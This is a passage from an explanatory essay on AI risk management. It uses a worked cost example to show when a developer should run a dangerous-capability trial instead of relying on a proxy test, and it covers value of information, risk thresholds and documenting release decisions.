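The chance that the model is dangerous is therefore about 7%, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from cases where the written tests mislead. A larger margin does little to reduce the risk from these cases. If the predicted score were 30 instead of 50, the first term would almost vanish, but the total would still be 5%.

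Ord and his co-authors mainly considered much smaller probabilities. In their example, a report gives a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million. They say the correction hardly matters when the calculated risk is already moderately high. It matters here, even though the calculated risk is 2%, because a proxy test is much more likely to be wrong than a careful scientific argument.

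It is hard to say how much more likely. As a rough guide to flaws in research, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. A developer could instead count how often its written tests gave the wrong result for earlier models. But a clean record with 12 models would be weak evidence, since a test that is wrong 10% of the time has a 28% chance of being right 12 times in a row (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28). The developer would need 29 correct results in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%.

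The 50% is even less certain. It is the estimate of a developer that knows almost nothing about the model's danger once it disregards the written tests. If other evidence suggested that only one in ten models of this kind is dangerous, the total would fall to about 3%.

A second proxy can help if it would fail for different reasons from the first. Suppose the developer watches novices practise with harmless materials, and this also suggests that the model is safe. If each proxy has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If the chance of danger is still 2% when at least one proxy works, the overall chance of danger falls from 6.9% to about 2.5%. Another set of written questions would help much less, since it would probably fail for the same reason as the first set.

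### What the trial is worth

The developer can now compare the expected costs of its three choices:

- ordinary release: 0.069 × 200 ≈ 14
- strict safeguards: 10
- trial first: 4 + 0.069 × 10 ≈ 4.7

Running the trial first is cheapest because the developer then needs the strict safeguards only about 7% of the time. Economists call the saving from better evidence the value of information. Without the trial, the developer's best choice costs 10. If it already knew the answer, its expected cost would be 0.7. A perfect answer is therefore worth about 9.3, which is the most the developer should pay for any test of this question.

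If the proxy could not fail, the decision would be different. At a 2.1% chance of danger, the expected loss is 4.1 for ordinary release and 4.2 for running the trial first. A developer that counted only the errors inside its margin would calculate a slightly lower expected loss from skipping the trial.

*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to toxicity tests. It compares two imaginary regulators. One balances the cost of controlling a chemical against the harm it prevents. The other acts on a fixed risk limit, and asks for more data whenever it is less than 95% sure whether the risk is above or below that limit.

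A developer that follows the second rule would clear the model based on the bound of 66 alone. It would not clear the model after accounting for proxy failure, because 6.9% is more than the 5% it allows. With these costs, a developer that follows the first rule is even stricter. It runs the trial when the chance of danger is between 2.1% and 60%, and goes straight to strict safeguards when the chance is above 60%.

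Running the trial first would still be worthwhile if it missed one dangerous model in five, because the expected loss would rise to 7.3, which is below 10. The trial would have to miss about two in five before strict safeguards became the better choice.

Hagiwara and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found lifetime cancer tests in rodents were not cost-effective for most chemicals. For AI, however, Bova and colleagues argue that information about future dangerous capabilities is very valuable because companies are spending so much to increase capabilities, though Bova and colleagues see very little investment in the tests.

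### If the trial is slow

The comparison so far leaves out the months the trial takes. According to *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, a full set of toxicity tests for a pesticide can cost $8 million to $16 million, and testing and assessment can take eight years or longer.

In one of Hagiwara and colleagues' imaginary cases, delay changes which of two tests is worth more. The quick test takes a year and costs $5,000, while the thorough one takes five years and costs $5 million. If both gave immediate answers, the thorough test would be worth more to the regulator with a fixed limit, at $36.7 billion against $31.4 billion. After allowing for harm during the wait, the quick test is worth more, at $28.9 billion against $23.1 billion. The sums are large because the chemical in this case reaches 350 million people and might be very toxic.

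A developer that holds its model back causes no such harm while it waits, but it loses sales and its customers go without a useful product. If each month of delay costs 1, a two-month trial raises the cost of testing first from 4.7 to 6.7. A six-month trial raises it to 10.7, slightly more than the cost of strict safeguards.

The developer can also release the model at once with strict safeguards and remove them if the trial clears the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice, in which developers add safeguards meant to be sufficient whatever the tests find and continue testing during a limited release. If the cost of 10 for strict safeguards is spread evenly over a year, this option costs about 6.2 with a two-month trial and 9.3 with a six-month one. In both cases, it costs less than waiting for the trial or keeping the safeguards for the whole year.

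### If the trial is dangerous

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists harm during testing among the risks of dangerous-capability evaluations. If the trial had a 5% chance of causing the full harm of 200, its expected cost would rise by 10. Testing first would then have an expected cost of 14.7, more than either alternative, and strict safeguards would have the lowest. Testing first and strict safeguards have the same expected cost when the trial's chance of causing the full harm is about 2.7%.

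The same mistake can make a proxy misleading and a test dangerous. Ord and colleagues describe Castle Bravo, a US nuclear test in 1954. Its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. A developer that might be wrong about what its model can do might also be wrong about how well it has contained the test.

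The 5% is probably too high for a laboratory trial that uses only harmless materials. In cyber tests, accidents are more likely but have so far caused much less than catastrophic harm. If a set of tests had a 50% chance of a breach that did 2% of the full harm, the expected harm would be 2, and testing first would still be the best choice, at 6.7. But the people harmed may be outsiders, and a saving for the developer does not by itself justify putting them at risk.

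Better containment can also change the answer. Suppose the developer spends 2 to reduce the 5% chance to 1%. Testing first then costs 8.7, so the trial is once again worth running.

### Which inputs change the decision?

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Chance of danger | Ordinary release | Strict safeguards | Trial first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 13.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
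| The proxy cannot fail | 2.1% | 4.1 | 10 | 4.2 |
| The two errors always move together | 11.1% | 22.1 | 10 | 5.1 |
| If the proxy fails, the chance of danger is 10% | 2.9% | 5.7 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Strict safeguards prevent only 80% of the harm | 6.9% | 13.7 | 12.7 | 7.4 |
| The trial costs 10 | 6.9% | 13.7 | 10 | 10.7 |
| The developer counts only a tenth of the harm | 6.9% | 1.4 | 10 | 4.7 |

The developer should run the trial whichever assumption it makes about correlated errors, even though that assumption determined whether the model passed.

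The last row matters most in practice because a company pays for its own tests and safeguards, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a biological attack. If the company counts only the 20 it might lose itself, ordinary release looks by far the cheapest option, even though the model is just as dangerous.

### Setting a limit on the risk

Other industries deal with this problem partly through risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For British nuclear plants, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

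A limit of this kind can rule out the cheapest choice. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 1% chance that a dangerous model is released with ordinary safeguards. Releasing the model with ordinary safeguards and no trial exceeds that limit, because the chance is 6.9%. Running the trial that misses one dangerous model in five lowers the chance to about 1.4%, which is still too high. The developer must either improve the trial until it catches at least 85% of dangerous models or use strict safeguards.

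Some risk limits tighten faster than the harm grows. The Dutch nuclear limit allows an accident that kills 100 people to be only a hundredth as likely as one that kills 10, whereas a limit based on expected harm would allow it to be a tenth as likely. Regulators who choose such a rule are more averse to large disasters than the calculations in this example imply.

Developers could also use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, such as the 70 in the example. The developer would estimate the likely harm at each score and set the capability threshold where that harm exceeds the risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend this as the main use of risk thresholds for now. They think regulators should ideally set the risk thresholds, because the public bears much of the risk. They want risk estimates to inform decisions about AI, not determine them, until the estimates become more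 reliable.

### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

The main objection to this exercise is that nobody knows the true values of the 10% and 50% figures. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimating the risks of AI is extremely hard. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know about their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the lack of reliable risk estimates as one reason companies use capability thresholds.

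*Dark Speculation* (2025) takes the objection further. It applies the idea of "radical uncertainty", in which people cannot conceive of all the events that matter, to AI. If so, even if the 10% is right, the model might cause harm that neither the written tests nor the trial was meant to detect and that the table of costs leaves out.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that numbers can also give a false impression of precision. They are easy to manipulate too. A developer that wanted to skip the trial would only have to set the chance of proxy failure to zero, and ordinary release would come out best by less than 0.1. To make manipulation harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one step on the way to the harm without judging the total.

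The best reply is that the developer has to choose anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials before its last launch. It argues that imprecise and disputed expert estimates are normal in risk management, and that people have to work with them when doing nothing is also a choice. A developer that weighs the costs in this example and still releases the model untested is acting as if the chance of danger were below 2.1%. Stating the figure lets other people ask why the developer believes it.

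The developer also needs only a rough probability, because running the trial is the cheapest choice anywhere between 2.1% and 60%. Two experts who put the chance at 5% and 40% could therefore agree to run it. They would have to settle their disagreement only if one of them put the chance close to 2%. This approach works less well when the costs are as uncertain as the probability, and it doesn't help with harms nobody has imagined.

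Researchers have begun to make such estimates for real risks. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario and gave confidence intervals. The researchers then combined the estimates by simulating many possible outcomes. This shows that experts can produce such numbers, but not that the numbers are accurate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI against which to check such models. They argue that a numerical prediction is still easier to check than a prediction that damage will increase "significantly". If a developer predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and the yearly figures show no increase, it has a reason to review its model.

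### What the developer should write down

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave safety margins out when they apply their thresholds, which makes it hard for outsiders to understand the risk. A written justification would expose that omission. It should record:

- which test is missing, why the developer did not run it, and what running it would cost
- what the developer used instead, how well that predicted the missing result for earlier models, and how the new model differs from them
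- the threshold, the predicted score, each allowance, and the assumption about whether the errors are independent
- the chance that the proxy is a false guide, and who estimated it
- the choices the developer compared, what each would cost, and who would bear the cost or the harm
- how far the inputs could change before a different choice became better
- the person who accepted the remaining risk
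- the findings that would reopen the decision, and the date on which it expires.

The developer should write down the threshold and the method before it sees the test results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it, so a fixed plan is not always desirable. The developer could allow changes as long as it records each one and the reason for it.

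The Forum also says that developers may separate the people who run the tests from the decision-maker, who typically has the authority to stop a release and takes formal responsibility for the remaining risk. Naming this person is especially useful when a test is missing, because otherwise each team may assume that another has dealt with the gap.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. The record should therefore state which kinds of harm the developer did not consider.

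The developer can use the margin to set the expiry date. Suppose it had good evidence that the errors were independent and released the model with ordinary safeguards because the bound was 66. If better prompting and tools add about 1 point a month, the bound reaches 70 after four months, so the justification should expire by then. It should expire sooner if the developer fine-tunes the model, gives it new tools, or learns that the written tests misjudged a similar model.

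A decision to use strict safeguards also needs an expiry date. By that date, the developer should check whether the safeguards still work and whether a safer or cheaper version of the skipped test has become available.
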